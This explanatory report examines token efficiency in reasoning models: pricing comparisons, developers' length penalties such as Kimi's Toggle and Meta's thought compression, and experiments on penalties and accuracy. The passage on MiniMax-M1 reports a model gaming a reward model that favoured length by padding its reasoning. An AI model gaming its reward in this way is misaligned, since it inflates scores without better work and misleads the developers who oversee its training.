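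A comparison within one company reduces this problem. Artificial Analysis also found that, with both models at maximum effort, GPT-6 Astra cost about the same per task as GPT-5.6 Sol and scored 2 points higher. OpenAI's promotional rates for Sol were 40% of its rates for Astra for input, cached input and output. If Artificial Analysis used those rates, Astra used about 60% fewer tokens than Sol. If it used a higher price for Sol, the difference was smaller.

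Even a 60% reduction in tokens would not have lowered the customer's bill, because the higher price per token canceled it out. This is similar to the earlier example, in which the price per task stayed constant. OpenAI did not necessarily earn more per task, since Astra may also cost more to run per token.

In another comparison, the price per token explains nearly all of the difference in cost. OpenAI estimates that GPT-5.6 Luna outperforms Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at a cost per task nearly 99% lower. Luna's prices per token after the July cut were about 98% below Fable 5's, so with equal token use it would still have been about 98% cheaper. The remaining difference is consistent with Luna using fewer tokens, but it is too small, and the estimate too rounded, to show how many fewer.

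### Fewer tokens without a length penalty

OpenAI's own tests suggest that Astra uses fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol, though the company gives few counts. ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI reports that Astra succeeded on 42.4% of these tasks and Sol on 30.3%, and that Astra used "substantially fewer output tokens". In a similar test with flaws from June to August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%, and Astra again used far fewer tokens.

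Results like these could arise without training for brevity. An agent that solves a problem can stop, while one that is stuck may continue until it reaches a limit. If Sol failed on most of the recent flaws, its average token count mostly measures the length of its failed attempts. Comparing only tasks that both models solve, as Bai and colleagues did in their study of coding agents, reduces this effect.

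Retries have a similar effect on the cost of finished work. Suppose an agent uses 100,000 tokens per attempt and a user repeats the task until it succeeds. If each attempt has a 50% chance of success, the user needs two attempts on average, or 200,000 tokens. If the chance is 80%, the average falls to 1.25 attempts, or 125,000 tokens, which is 37.5% fewer tokens per finished task.

A more capable model may also take fewer steps because it understands the task sooner. In ARC-AGI-3, a model must work out how unfamiliar game-like environments behave. Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said Astra used its actions more efficiently than the foundation's human baseline on 96% of levels. Skipping checks would not explain that result, because a model that misread the rules would waste moves.

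The same test shows how much the surrounding software affects cost. Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000 with the foundation's default harness, the program that passes information between a model and a test. The same trained model scored 99.9% for about $19,000, or 27% less, with an OpenAI harness that preserved the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long histories.

### Time per task

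OpenAI also advertises how quickly its models finish tasks. On OSWorld 2.0, which tests how well agents operate a computer, Astra scored 72.6% and needed about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and needed about 75. The scores include partial credit for incomplete tasks, and OpenAI estimated the times by modeling delays.

Time is an imperfect measure of token use. An agent can finish sooner because it takes fewer steps, writes less at each step, generates tokens faster or waits less for other software. OpenAI's fast mode, for example, runs Astra at up to twice the standard speed for twice the price, so a customer may get the same number of tokens in half the time. When OpenAI launched Astra, it also updated the software Codex uses to operate a computer. It reports that the update and the new model together increased speed 1.9-fold on Mind2Web, a test of web browsing.

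Even if the OSWorld times did reflect token use, Astra, the faster model, would have cost about a third more than GPT-5.6 Sol. It would have used about 53% as many tokens, but at 2.5 times the promotional price per token.

### Total use keeps growing

The total number of tokens a company sells can rise even when the same task takes fewer tokens. If each task takes 40% fewer tokens and customers run twice as many tasks, total use goes up by 20%. Customers may also choose longer tasks that earlier models could not complete.

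Anthropic's sales suggest strong growth of this kind. The company estimates that price cuts and discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Without them, revenue would have grown by about 52% in three months instead of 47%. Its net revenue retention was about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier were now spending about nine times as much. Since most of this revenue depends on usage and prices were falling, these customers must have bought much more computation. The number of tokens is uncertain because they may have shifted between cheap and expensive models.

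Agents account for much of the difference from earlier chat models. A chat model without a chain of thought might answer a question in 300 tokens. In GameLogicBench, the coding test described earlier, Claude Opus 5 wrote about 250 times as many per task and re-read millions more. Teams of agents use even more. Sacra describes a search of biological data in which about 950 Claude agents used 210 million tokens in 21 hours, about 220,000 each. Anthropic advertises that Fable 5.2 can work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, agents that carry out parts of a larger task.

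Both companies also let customers buy more reasoning. OpenAI's enterprise rate card lists effort levels from "light" to "ultra", and customers pay for the extra tokens that higher levels use. Anthropic reports most of Fable 5.2's benchmark scores at the highest effort available. The high score and low cost per task that a buyer sees may therefore come from different settings.

Subscriptions complicate the incentive further, because OpenAI's paid plans include limited allowances. After the July price cuts, OpenAI kept subscription prices and allowances the same but deducted fewer credits for work with Luna and Terra. If the deduction for Luna fell by 80%, as its price did, a subscriber could use five times as many Luna tokens for the same fee. When a model becomes more concise, a subscriber who always reaches the limit can complete more tasks, so OpenAI still generates about as many tokens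 and saves little.

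## What developers say they train for

Some developers have said that they deliberately trained models to write less, which prices and token counts cannot show. A few have published the reward they used. The most detailed accounts come from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that used a different form of length control in each of three Kimi models. Meta has confirmed that it penalizes long reasoning but has given no formula. OpenAI has described only the result it trained for.

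### Kimi k1.5 and its length reward

Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, report that their model's responses grew much longer during reinforcement learning. Accuracy rose as well, but they wanted to limit the growth because long reasoning is expensive in both training and use, and because people often dislike it. They added a length reward that compares each attempt at a problem with the other attempts at the same problem. For an attempt of L tokens, where the shortest attempt has Lmin tokens and the longest has Lmax, the length score is

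s = 0.5 − (L − Lmin) / (Lmax − Lmin)

A correct attempt receives s as its length reward. A wrong attempt receives s if s is negative and zero otherwise. The training software multiplies the length reward by a weight and adds the result to the reward for correctness. Four invented attempts show how this works.

| Attempt | Tokens | s | Length reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
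| Correct | 6,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | 4,000 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Wrong | 10,000 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A wrong attempt never earns a bonus, so the model gains nothing by guessing quickly. If a correct answer is worth one point and the weight is 1, even the longest correct attempt scores 0.5 in total, more than any wrong attempt can.

The formula still has a weakness on hard problems. If every attempt fails, only the length reward separates them, so training favors the shortest ones. The method of Yuan and colleagues, described earlier, avoids this because it penalizes length only in correct answers. The pressure to shorten outputs also doesn't ease as they shrink. When all the attempts are close to 1,000 tokens long, the shortest correct one still gains half a point and the longest loses half a point.

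In early tests, the length reward slowed the start of training, so Du and colleagues first trained without it and then applied it at constant strength.

Du and colleagues also trained a version of the model to reason briefly. They started from a model that had already learned to reason at length and trained it further with the length reward and a much lower limit on rollout length, so that even a correct attempt lost points if it ran too long. The short version scored 60.8% on AIME, a difficult mathematics contest for high-school students, using about 3,300 tokens per problem, while the long version scored 77.5%. On MATH 500, a set of mostly easier problems, the gap was only 1.6 points. They also tried averaging the weights of a long-reasoning and a short-reasoning model, and training on the shortest correct answer out of eight, but reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy for the tokens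 used.

### Kimi K2 and fixed limits

When training Kimi K2, released in July 2025, Moonshot capped the number of tokens in each rollout according to the type of task. The training software cut off and penalized rollouts that exceeded the cap. Moonshot gave cost as the reason. It accepted that longer responses can help with complex reasoning, but judged that on other tasks the benefit often doesn't justify the extra inference. It reported a large gain in token efficiency but gave no figure. The finished model's reasoning is at most a paragraph long.

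A fixed token limit puts severe pressure on a model to shorten rollouts that exceed it, but none to shorten those below it. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, a correct answer earns the same reward at 500 tokens as at 3,900. Moonshot later found that models trained under rigid budgets often fail to use a larger one when later given it, and reason too briefly on complex problems. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) calls this problem "length-overfitting".

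Suppose a model can try to solve a hard problem directly, which takes 8,000 tokens and works 30% of the time, or search through many cases, which takes 30,000 tokens and works 80% of the time. If training limits each attempt to 10,000 tokens, the search never earns a reward, while the direct approach earns 0.3 points on average. Training makes the search rarer until the model almost never tries it. Even if a user later allows 100,000 tokens, the model still stops after about 8,000, because training taught it to finish there. More reinforcement learning may not easily restore the search, since it can only reward attempts that the model still makes.

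### Kimi K2.5 and Toggle

Moonshot's remedy, called Toggle, switches between two rewards every m training steps. Let r be the ordinary reward, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. In the unrestricted phase, the reward is simply r, and the model can write up to the maximum length. In the budget phase, the reward is

r, if p < λ or L ≤ B; otherwise 0

where p is the model's average accuracy over its current attempts at the problem, λ is an accuracy threshold, L is the length of the attempt and B is the problem's token budget. The budget therefore applies only to problems that the model already solves fairly reliably.

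Moonshot sets the token budget, B, from the lengths of the model's own correct answers at the start of training. If five correct answers took 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens and Moonshot chose the median, the budget would be 8,000. Suppose the threshold is a 60% success rate. If the model later solves the problem in eight out of ten attempts, a correct answer of 12,000 tokens earns nothing in the budget phase. If it solves the problem in only four out of ten, the same answer earns the full point. In the unrestricted phase, the answer earns the full point in both cases, so the model is still rewarded for long solutions that work.

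Moonshot keeps the budget for each problem fixed throughout training. If it recalculated the budget from the model's latest answers, the budget would shrink as the answers got shorter, and the model would face a tighter limit each time it stayed within the previous one.

Moonshot tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model. Toggle cut output by 25 to 30% on average, with what *Kimi K2.5* calls a negligible effect on performance. When Moonshot trained only on mathematics and programming, the model also wrote less on tests of science and general knowledge, and its scores on them fell slightly. Repeated verification and mechanical calculation became much less common. The scores suggest that most of the verification the model dropped was redundant on these tests, but they don't show whether it would have caught errors in other work.

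The saving in the released model, K2.5, is smaller. Across seven tests of mathematics, programming and expert knowledge, it averaged about 24,000 output tokens per problem, 16% fewer than K2 Thinking, and scored higher on all seven. It used 28% fewer tokens on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, but slightly more on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions. Moonshot changed much else between the two models, including the training data, so the comparison does not isolate Toggle's effect.

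K2.5 was also still wordy compared with its competitors. Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged about 14,000 tokens on the same seven tests and scored higher than K2.5 on six of them. The two companies split text into tokens differently, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. So publishing a length penalty isn't evidence that a developer's models are more concise than those of developers who publish nothing.

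Moonshot says it used the budget reward in training K2.5 to "optimize resource consumption". It also trained the model to run several agents in parallel to finish tasks sooner.

### Muse Spark and "thought compression"

Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that serving reasoning "to billions of users requires efficient use of reasoning tokens". It trains the model with reinforcement learning that "maximizes correctness subject to a penalty on thinking time".

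Meta has not published the formula. The simplest reward that fits its description is

reward = correctness − c × tokens

where c is a charge for each token. If c is one point per 100,000 tokens, then 10,000 more tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points.

On some tests, including AIME, Muse Spark first improved under this penalty by reasoning for longer. It then began to solve problems with far fewer tokens, a change Meta calls "thought compression". After that, its solutions grew longer again and its performance improved further.

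The simple formula suggests why. Early in training, longer reasoning may raise accuracy enough to outweigh the penalty for using more tokens. Once those gains slow, the model gets a higher reward by reaching the same answers in fewer tokens. If the shorter style makes each token more useful, adding tokens can increase the reward again.

Meta gives no figure for the tokens saved. According to a blog post on monkfrom.earth, Artificial Analysis found that Muse Spark used 58 million output tokens to complete a set of tests, compared with 120 million for GPT-5.4 and 157 million for Claude Opus 4.6. These counts are consistent with the penalty having worked, but the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5.4 scored higher than Muse Spark. A proper test would compare Muse Spark with a version trained without the penalty.

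At launch, Meta offered the model through its own website and app, and gave only selected developers a private preview of paid access. It had little revenue from token sales to lose, so the economic case for shorter reasoning was strong. Meta also wanted speed, and introduced a mode in which several agents reason in parallel so that the model can reason more about hard problems without a much longer wait. That mode uses more tokens in total, so Meta was not trying to minimize tokens everywhere.

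### Penalties that create effort levels

Other developers use length penalties to let customers choose between short and long reasoning. In *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs*, the machine learning researcher Raschka reviewed how developers train several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, to offer this choice.

During reinforcement learning for its model Inkling, the American company Thinking Machines Lab put an effort level between 0 and 1 in the system message and adjusted the penalty for each token to match. The company has not published the exact formula, but Raschka infers that the reward resembles the one above, with c depending on the effort level. If c at high effort is a tenth of its earlier value, 10,000 more tokens need to raise the chance of success by only one percentage point, instead of ten, to be worth using. The model thus learns to stop earlier when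 the system message sets a lower effort level.

DeepSeek trained separate versions of DeepSeek V4 for its effort modes and then combined them into one model. The highest mode had a milder length penalty and more room for text than the ordinary reasoning mode. It also has its own instruction, which begins "Reasoning Effort: Absolute maximum with no shortcuts permitted." Raschka points out that adding the same words to another model's prompt would not have the same effect. DeepSeek has not disclosed the size of the penalties.

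During reinforcement learning for Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia adjusted rewards for length on only about 2.5% of the problems, which used the model's cheaper "medium-effort" mode. Nvidia had first taught the model this mode with examples that one of OpenAI's open models wrote at medium effort. A model can therefore learn brevity from another developer's model through its training data, even if its own developer never penalizes length.

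Alibaba's Qwen3 has a simpler switch between reasoning and answering directly. Alibaba taught the model to use it mainly by showing it examples of both kinds of response, with the reasoning section left empty in the direct answers. The switch saves tokens whenever the user turns reasoning off, and it doesn't require a length penalty.

Moonshot has also moved toward training at different effort levels. The summary of *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report on its July 2026 model, describes reinforcement learning at several effort levels. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an outside commentary, Moonshot trained nine teacher models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

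How much a company saves by offering effort levels depends heavily on the default. Moonshot, which sells its models under the Kimi brand, launched K3 with the most expensive level, maximum effort, as the default and promised lower levels later (Kimi, 2026). Its current documentation still gives "max" as the default. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that the company had to pause new subscriptions because it was short of computing capacity. A shortage gives a company more reason to cut tokens, but Moonshot kept the default at maximum. It may have judged that K3's reputation depended on its best performance.

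### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

In the September 2026 statement quoted earlier, OpenAI described training Astra to use fewer tokens and retries but did not explain how. The description is consistent with a length penalty, a penalty on agent steps, or training on short examples. Rewarding correctness alone could also produce part of the effect by reducing retries.

OpenAI says it wants to deliver "more useful work per dollar" to customers, with less rework. The same post quotes Serena Ge, chief executive of Datacurve, as saying that Astra set a record of 74% on the coding test DeepSWE with fewer steps than any earlier leading model. Her comment supports the claim that Astra is efficient, but she does not discuss how OpenAI trained it.

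OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, describes Astra as a model that tends to give detailed replies with lists and tables. Astra also tests its code thoroughly before treating a task as complete, and may run broader tests than a small task requires. OpenAI supplies prompts that customers can use to reduce both the detail and the testing. If OpenAI did penalize length in training, the penalty did not stop Astra from testing its code.

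The guide also contains a prompt that tells Astra not to settle for a partial solution "to save time, effort or tokens". OpenAI offers this prompt because Astra sometimes stops to ask for clarification when the user expects it to go ahead, so it is not an admission that training for efficiency led the model to cut corners.

Customers also cannot switch off reasoning on Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, though OpenAI allows it on the cheaper GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna. A company that wanted only to minimize tokens would have little reason to withhold that option from its most expensive models.

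OpenAI has not published how it trains its effort settings. Its open gpt-oss models take the effort level from a line in the system prompt. Raschka suspects that OpenAI used a mix of length-dependent rewards and worked examples to teach both these models and GPT-5.6 to follow such instructions. This is an informed guess about earlier models and doesn't establish how OpenAI trained Astra.

### Length control for reasons other than cost

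MiniMax, a Chinese developer, found that part of the reward used to train its MiniMax-M1 model encouraged unnecessary length. The company began reinforcement learning with problems that a program could check, and gradually added general tasks that another model, called a reward model, had to grade. The reward model gave higher scores to longer reasoning, and MiniMax-M1 learned to raise its score by writing more. This bias was hard to remove. MiniMax watched for the behavior during training and readjusted the reward model whenever it appeared.

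If a reward model gives the longer of two equally good answers an extra 0.1 points, those points train the model to pad its reasoning. Removing them would be worthwhile even if tokens were free. But the trained model would then write less, so an observer who saw only the token counts might conclude that the developer was trying to save money.

Developers also influence length when they choose examples for a model to imitate. Developers of open-weight reasoning models commonly train them first on selected reasoning traces, then with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and finally on people's preferences. For DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek discarded traces that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. It did this to make the text readable, but removing long paragraphs may also favor shorter reasoning. For Qwen3, Alibaba removed traces that showed guesswork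 or contradicted their own final answer, which could make reasoning longer or shorter depending on the length of the traces removed.

The reward for the visible reply can have a similar effect. Moonshot's reward models assess K2.5's replies for qualities that include an "appropriate level of detail". A reply can lose points under this standard for being too long or too short, even without an explicit penalty for token use.

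### Stated practice, stated motive and inference

Many developers of open-weight models do not disclose how strongly they shape the chain of thought, and developers of closed models usually publish less about their rewards. Anthropic, for instance, says it uses training as one way to limit verbosity. A model card or technical report that doesn't mention a length penalty is not evidence of whether the developer used one. The table's last column gives the conclusion that the public record best supports.

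| Model | Stated practice | Stated motive | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi k1.5 | Reward for shorter attempts | Training cost, inference cost and users' preferences | Cost was one of several motives |
| Kimi K2 | Token limit for each type of task | Longer answers often not worth their inference cost | Cost directly shaped the reward |
| Kimi K2.5 | Alternating budget-limited and unrestricted phases | Lower resource use without losing the ability to reason at length | Cost shaped the reward, but Moonshot tried to limit the harm |
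| Muse Spark | Penalty on thinking time | Serving billions of users | Serving cost was probably a main motive, along with speed |
| Inkling and DeepSeek V4 | Length penalty that varies with effort | Selectable levels of effort | Savings depend on which level the user or company selects |
| GPT-6 Astra | Training for fewer tokens and retries, method undisclosed | Lower cost per task for customers | A length penalty is plausible but unconfirmed |
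| MiniMax-M1 | Readjusting a reward model that favored length | Stopping the model from exploiting the reward | The correction made sense regardless of cost |

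## Training experiments on length and accuracy

Some developers say they reward short outputs, but it is hard to tell from their released models how this affects accuracy, because each model differs from the last in many ways. Researchers can measure the effect on open models by training the same starting model with and without a length penalty. The results vary widely. Under one penalty, a model with 7 billion parameters lost up to nine points on standard mathematics tests. Under another, the same model wrote less than a third as much and became slightly more accurate.

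### A reward for short correct answers

Arora and Zanette apply their penalty only to correct answers. The reward is

1 − a × s(z) for a correct answer, and 0 for a wrong one

where a, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, sets the strength of the penalty. The value z compares an answer's length with the other correct answers to the same question. It is the length minus their average, divided by their standard deviation, a measure of how much the lengths vary. The sigmoid function, s(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns z into a number between 0 and 1, so even an extremely long correct answer earns more than 1 − a.

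Suppose a = 0.2 and a model attempts a question four times, answering correctly in three. The correct answers average 2,000 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 816.

| Attempt | Tokens | z | s(z) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1,000 | −1.22 | 0.23 | 0.955 |
| Correct | 2,000 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Correct | 3,000 | 1.22 | 0.77 | 0.845 |
| Wrong | 500 | – | – | 0 |

The training software then subtracts from each reward the average reward of the other three attempts, which gives about +0.37, +0.30, +0.23 and −0.90. Training on this question therefore mainly teaches the model to avoid the wrong answer, and only slightly to prefer the shortest correct one. If all four attempts were wrong, they would all score zero, so this reward, unlike the Kimi k1.5 reward, would not push the model toward shorter wrong answers.

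Arora and Zanette prove that this reward does not reduce accuracy in an idealized case, where a model can learn any pattern of responses and can produce at least one correct answer to every question. In that case, the model with the highest reward always answers correctly and in as few tokens as possible.

A real model doesn't know in advance which short answers are correct. Suppose it can solve a type of problem by a long method that works 90% of the time or a short one that works less often. Suppose also that each method supplies half of the correct answers. At a = 0.2, a correct answer receives a reward of about 0.85 by the long method and 0.95 by the short one, so the short method gets a higher average reward if it works more than about 81% of the time. At a = 0.4, it needs to work only about 71% of the time, because the stronger penalty makes a larger loss of accuracy worthwhile.

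### When the strength of the penalty cancels out

Many training programs subtract the average reward for a question from each answer's reward, then divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards. The division puts easy and hard questions on the same scale, which is sensible when the reward measures only correctness. Arora and Zanette had to leave it out because, with a length penalty, it can remove the developer's control over the penalty's strength.

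The problem arises when every attempt at a question is correct. Each reward is then 1 − a × s, and the rescaled value is

−a × (s − average s) / (a × standard deviation of s)

The two a's cancel. In the example, if the wrong answer is left out, the three correct answers get rescaled values of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. They would get the same values with a penalty one-tenth as strong.

When the wrong answer is included, the rewards vary much more, and the rescaled values of the shortest and longest correct answers differ by only 0.28, compared with 2.45 without it. The pressure to be brief is therefore almost nine times as strong on questions the model always gets right, and these questions become more common as training makes the model more accurate.

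Arora and Zanette compared training with and without this rescaling at a mild penalty of a = 0.05. With rescaling, answers shrank rapidly and accuracy dropped sharply. *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, uses the same reward on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model and also omits the rescaling.

### Savings and losses by difficulty

Arora and Zanette trained two small reasoning models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. DeepSeek had made both by teaching Qwen models to imitate its much larger model, R1. Training took about 20 hours, for 100 steps on 3,200 mathematics problems, so shortening a model's reasoning takes little computing power. The table shows the larger model's average token count and accuracy on grade-school problems (GSM8K), harder problems (MATH500) and the 2024 AIME contest.

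| Test | Before training | Trained with a = 0 | Trained with a = 0.1 | Trained with a = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,547 tokens, 92.0% | 1,271 tokens, 92.6% | 528 tokens, 90.3% | 133 tokens, 83.6% |
| MATH500 | 4,086 tokens, 93.2% | 3,416 tokens, 92.7% | 2,568 tokens, 91.0% | 1,678 tokens, 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,837 tokens, 56.3% | 11,800 tokens, 54.1% | 10,802 tokens, 53.0% | 8,798 tokens, 49.9% |

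Compared with the original model, the penalty of 0.1 reduced token use by 66% on GSM8K, 37% on MATH500 and 16% on AIME, and lowered accuracy by 1.7, 2.2 and 3.3 points respectively. The penalty of 0.4 reduced token use by up to 91% and lowered accuracy by between 6 and 9 points on each test.

Easy problems yield larger savings partly because the original model's answers to them vary more in length. On GSM8K, the standard deviation of answer length for a typical question was 36% of the average, compared with 25% on AIME. Because the penalty measures length in standard deviations, it rewards a larger proportional cut on GSM8K. Answers to easy problems also contain more unnecessary text. When asked what 1 + 1 is, the original 7-billion-parameter model wrote more than a page, including digressions on binary numbers, set theory and Roman numerals. After training with a = 0.4, it answered in a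 few lines.

The column for a = 0 shows how much the model changed when trained without a penalty. Its answers became shorter on all three tests, which Arora and Zanette traced to a flaw in widely used training software. The software divided the learning signal from each answer by the answer's length, so each token in a short correct answer was reinforced more strongly than each token in a long one. When they corrected the flaw, average length hardly changed during training. A developer using the flawed software could therefore release a more concise model without intending to save tokens.

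The model trained with a = 0 is also the fairer point of comparison, because it had the same training apart from the penalty. Compared with that model, the penalty of 0.1 shortened responses by 58% on GSM8K, 25% on MATH500 and 8% on AIME, and accuracy fell by 2.3, 1.7 and 1.1 points respectively, so the largest loss was on the easiest test. But the AIME figures are imprecise, because the contest has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The model trained with a = 0.05 scored lower on AIME than the one trained with a = 0.1, despite its smaller penalty.

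Simpler methods of shortening the reasoning did worse. When Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate its own shortest correct answers, its AIME score fell from 56.3% to 18.3%. Cutting off the original model at 8,000 tokens reduced the score to 39.0%. Instructions in the prompt had almost no effect on length. On MATH500 questions, the model averaged 3,435 tokens when the prompt set a limit of 256 and 3,815 when it set a limit of 4,096. Today's leading models follow such instructions far better, but for these small models, training was the only way to get short reasoning without a large loss of accuracy.

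The models also reasoned more briefly on subjects outside the training data. On a set of logic puzzles, the 7-billion-parameter model used 36% fewer tokens at a = 0.1 and lost 2 points of accuracy. The 1.5-billion-parameter model lost much more at a = 0.4, where it used 86% fewer tokens and its accuracy fell from 45.0% to 24.1%. Some of that fall came from the training itself, since training without a penalty also lowered accuracy, to 39.0%, with large differences between runs. On AIME, the hardest of the mathematics tests, the same model lost only 7 points at a = 0.4. A developer who measures accuracy only on the kind of problem used in training could therefore miss the largest losses.

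### DLER and the simplest penalty

In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at the chipmaker Nvidia used a cruder penalty and got better results. They trained the same two DeepSeek models with a fixed limit of 4,000 tokens and gave a score of zero to any attempt that exceeded it, much as Moonshot did for Kimi K2. Earlier researchers had found that such limits reduce accuracy. Liu and colleagues argued that the rest of the training method was at fault, and changed three parts of it.

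Liu and colleagues first changed how rewards are rescaled. A tight length limit makes rewards noisy, because a sound attempt that runs slightly too long scores the same as a wrong one. The usual method, dividing by the standard deviation for each question, then distorts the learning signal. They divided instead by the standard deviation across the whole batch of 512 questions. AIME accuracy began to recover after about 100 steps with this change, whereas it kept falling during training with the usual method.

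Next, they loosened a cap on how much a single update can raise the probability of any one token. Only about 1% of tokens hit the cap, but many of these were words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which a model uses to start a new line of reasoning. Under the old cap, training could not fully reinforce these words even when they led to a correct answer, and the model settled too early on a narrow range of approaches.

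Finally, the researchers dropped questions on which all 16 attempts got the same score. At the start, every attempt scored zero on nearly half of the questions, mostly because the answers ran over the length limit. Later, every attempt earned full marks on about 40% of them, and training on these easy questions made the model briefer than necessary. Without this change, answers settled at about 2,000 tokens, although the limit was 4,000. With it, answers shrank quickly at first and then grew again as the model learned to use the available tokens.

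| Test | Original 7-billion-parameter model | After DLER |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 3,999 tokens, 93.6% | 1,634 tokens, 94.2% |
| AMC | 7,461 tokens, 82.9% | 2,512 tokens, 84.4% |
| Minerva | 5,199 tokens, 49.8% | 2,058 tokens, 53.9% |
| Olympiad Bench | 8,837 tokens, 58.2% | 2,592 tokens, 60.5% |
| AIME 2024 | 13,241 tokens, 55.4% | 3,230 tokens, 55.6% |

Average answer length over these five mathematics tests fell by 69%. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model it fell by 77%, and the AIME score rose from 29.8% to 34.4%. Answers shortened most on the hardest test, the reverse of Arora and Zanette's result. This is because a fixed limit affects the longest answers most, while their penalty compares each answer only with others to the same question.

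These results show that a model can do as well on mathematics after training cuts most of its reasoning text, but they don't show that shorter reasoning made it more accurate. Liu and colleagues compare their models mainly with the originals, which did not receive the extra training on competition problems. A model trained in the same way without the limit might have improved more.

The method also worked less well on a stronger model. When Liu and colleagues applied it with a 6,000-token limit to an 8-billion-parameter Nemotron model from Nvidia, answers became 54% shorter, but the AIME score fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They blame the public training problems, which were too easy for a model that Nvidia had trained on better private data. They recovered the lost accuracy by adding only the largest weight changes, scaled down, to the original model, and answers were still 46% shorter. An outside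 developer who fine-tunes someone else's model would probably face the same problem, but a company with its own training data might not.

Once Liu and colleagues had fixed the training method, the choice of penalty mattered less. They tried several published penalties with the same recipe and found that each gave a different balance between length and accuracy, but none improved on the others in both. The fixed limit also makes training cheaper, because the software can stop a rollout as soon as it reaches the limit, while the other penalties need the full text of every long rollout.

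Shorter reasoning does not always reduce total computation, because the savings can be used to generate more answers. On one Nvidia processor, the original 7-billion-parameter model took 93 seconds to generate a single answer to an AIME question. The DLER version generated 256 answers in 85 seconds, and at least one of them was right for 83% of the questions. As with the small models discussed earlier, generating many answers helps only if there is a way to identify the correct one.

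### Penalties that depend on difficulty

A penalty can also vary with how hard a question is for the model. Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested a reward of this kind called ALP:

reward = correctness − β × L × max(p, 1/G)

Here correctness is 1 or 0, L is the answer's length in tokens, p is the share of the model's current attempts at the question that succeed, G is the number of attempts, and β sets the overall strength of the length penalty. Suppose β is one point per 100,000 tokens and the model makes 16 attempts per question. A 5,000-token answer loses 0.05 points on a question the model always solves, and about 0.006 points on a question it solves in 2 of 16 attempts.

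This penalty partly corrects itself, because it shrinks if the model cuts reasoning it needed and its success rate falls. The term 1/G keeps a small penalty in place even when every attempt fails, so shorter failed attempts still get a slightly higher reward.

Liu and colleagues added a simple difficulty-based length limit to DLER. They trained their finished models for 150 more steps with a limit of 2,000 tokens on questions the model answered correctly more than half the time, and 4,000 on the rest. Average length fell from 2,466 to 2,106 tokens for the smaller model and from 2,405 to 2,167 for the larger one. Accuracy stayed about the same on most tests, though the larger model's AIME score fell from 55.6% to 53.9%.

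Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues, in *Correct Concise and Complete*, penalize only the tokens that a model writes after it first reaches the correct answer. If it reaches the answer after 2,000 tokens and stops after 5,000, the penalty applies to the last 3,000. Averaged over seven reasoning tasks, this shortened the output of an 8-billion-parameter model by 28% and that of a 32-billion-parameter model by 40%, while accuracy fell by 1.6 and 2.5 points respectively. The penalized text includes any checking the model does after reaching the correct answer. On a new problem, the model isn't told whether its first answer is right, so it may also skip checks when that answer is wrong. That could account for some of the lost accuracy.

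### Gradual and indirect methods

The timing of a length penalty matters as well as its size. The lazy penalty of Yuan and colleagues, described earlier, acts only on correct answers and only while accuracy is stable. *Train Long, Think Short (2025)* describes a schedule that starts with a generous token budget and tightens it during training. On five mathematics tests, models trained this way were more accurate than models that had the final budget from the start. A plausible reason is that a model has to find a working method before it can learn to shorten it, and a tight budget makes finding one harder.

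In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, Ayoub et al. made the reward for a correct answer slightly smaller the later it came. If a correct answer started at 1 point and each token multiplied its value by 0.99999, an answer after 10,000 tokens would be worth about 0.90 points and one after 1,000 tokens about 0.99. A wrong answer is worth nothing at any length. Ayoub et al. found that a small discount shortened chains of thought while preserving accuracy.

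Developers can also shorten answers without changing the reward, by choosing which attempts the model learns from. *Sample More to Think Less* presents a method called GFPO, which samples more attempts at each problem and trains only on the shortest, or on those with the most reward per token. On Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning model, selecting by length cut "length inflation", the text that ordinary reinforcement learning had added to answers, by 46 to 71% without reducing accuracy. The whole answer shrinks by a smaller percentage. If training lengthened answers from 10,000 to 14,000 tokens, removing half of the inflation would bring them to 12,000, a saving of 14%. The method also makes training more expensive, because the developer pays to generate attempts that the model never learns from. Nohara and colleagues tried GFPO in their own experiments and could not reproduce the reduction in length.

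### Where plain penalties fail

A plain length penalty can do far more harm than these careful designs, especially to a model whose answers are already short. Suppose a small model answers a grade-school word problem in 80 tokens, enough for a few lines of arithmetic. If the penalty pushes it down to 30, it has to skip some of those lines and will probably make more mistakes. Arora and Zanette's larger model could cut 1,000 tokens from its answers to such problems because they were far longer to begin with.

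In the RecGPT-Mobile-V2 experiment described earlier, a simple length penalty left the model worse than before training. A single global penalty treats every token the same, even though reasoning helps much more on some inputs than on others.

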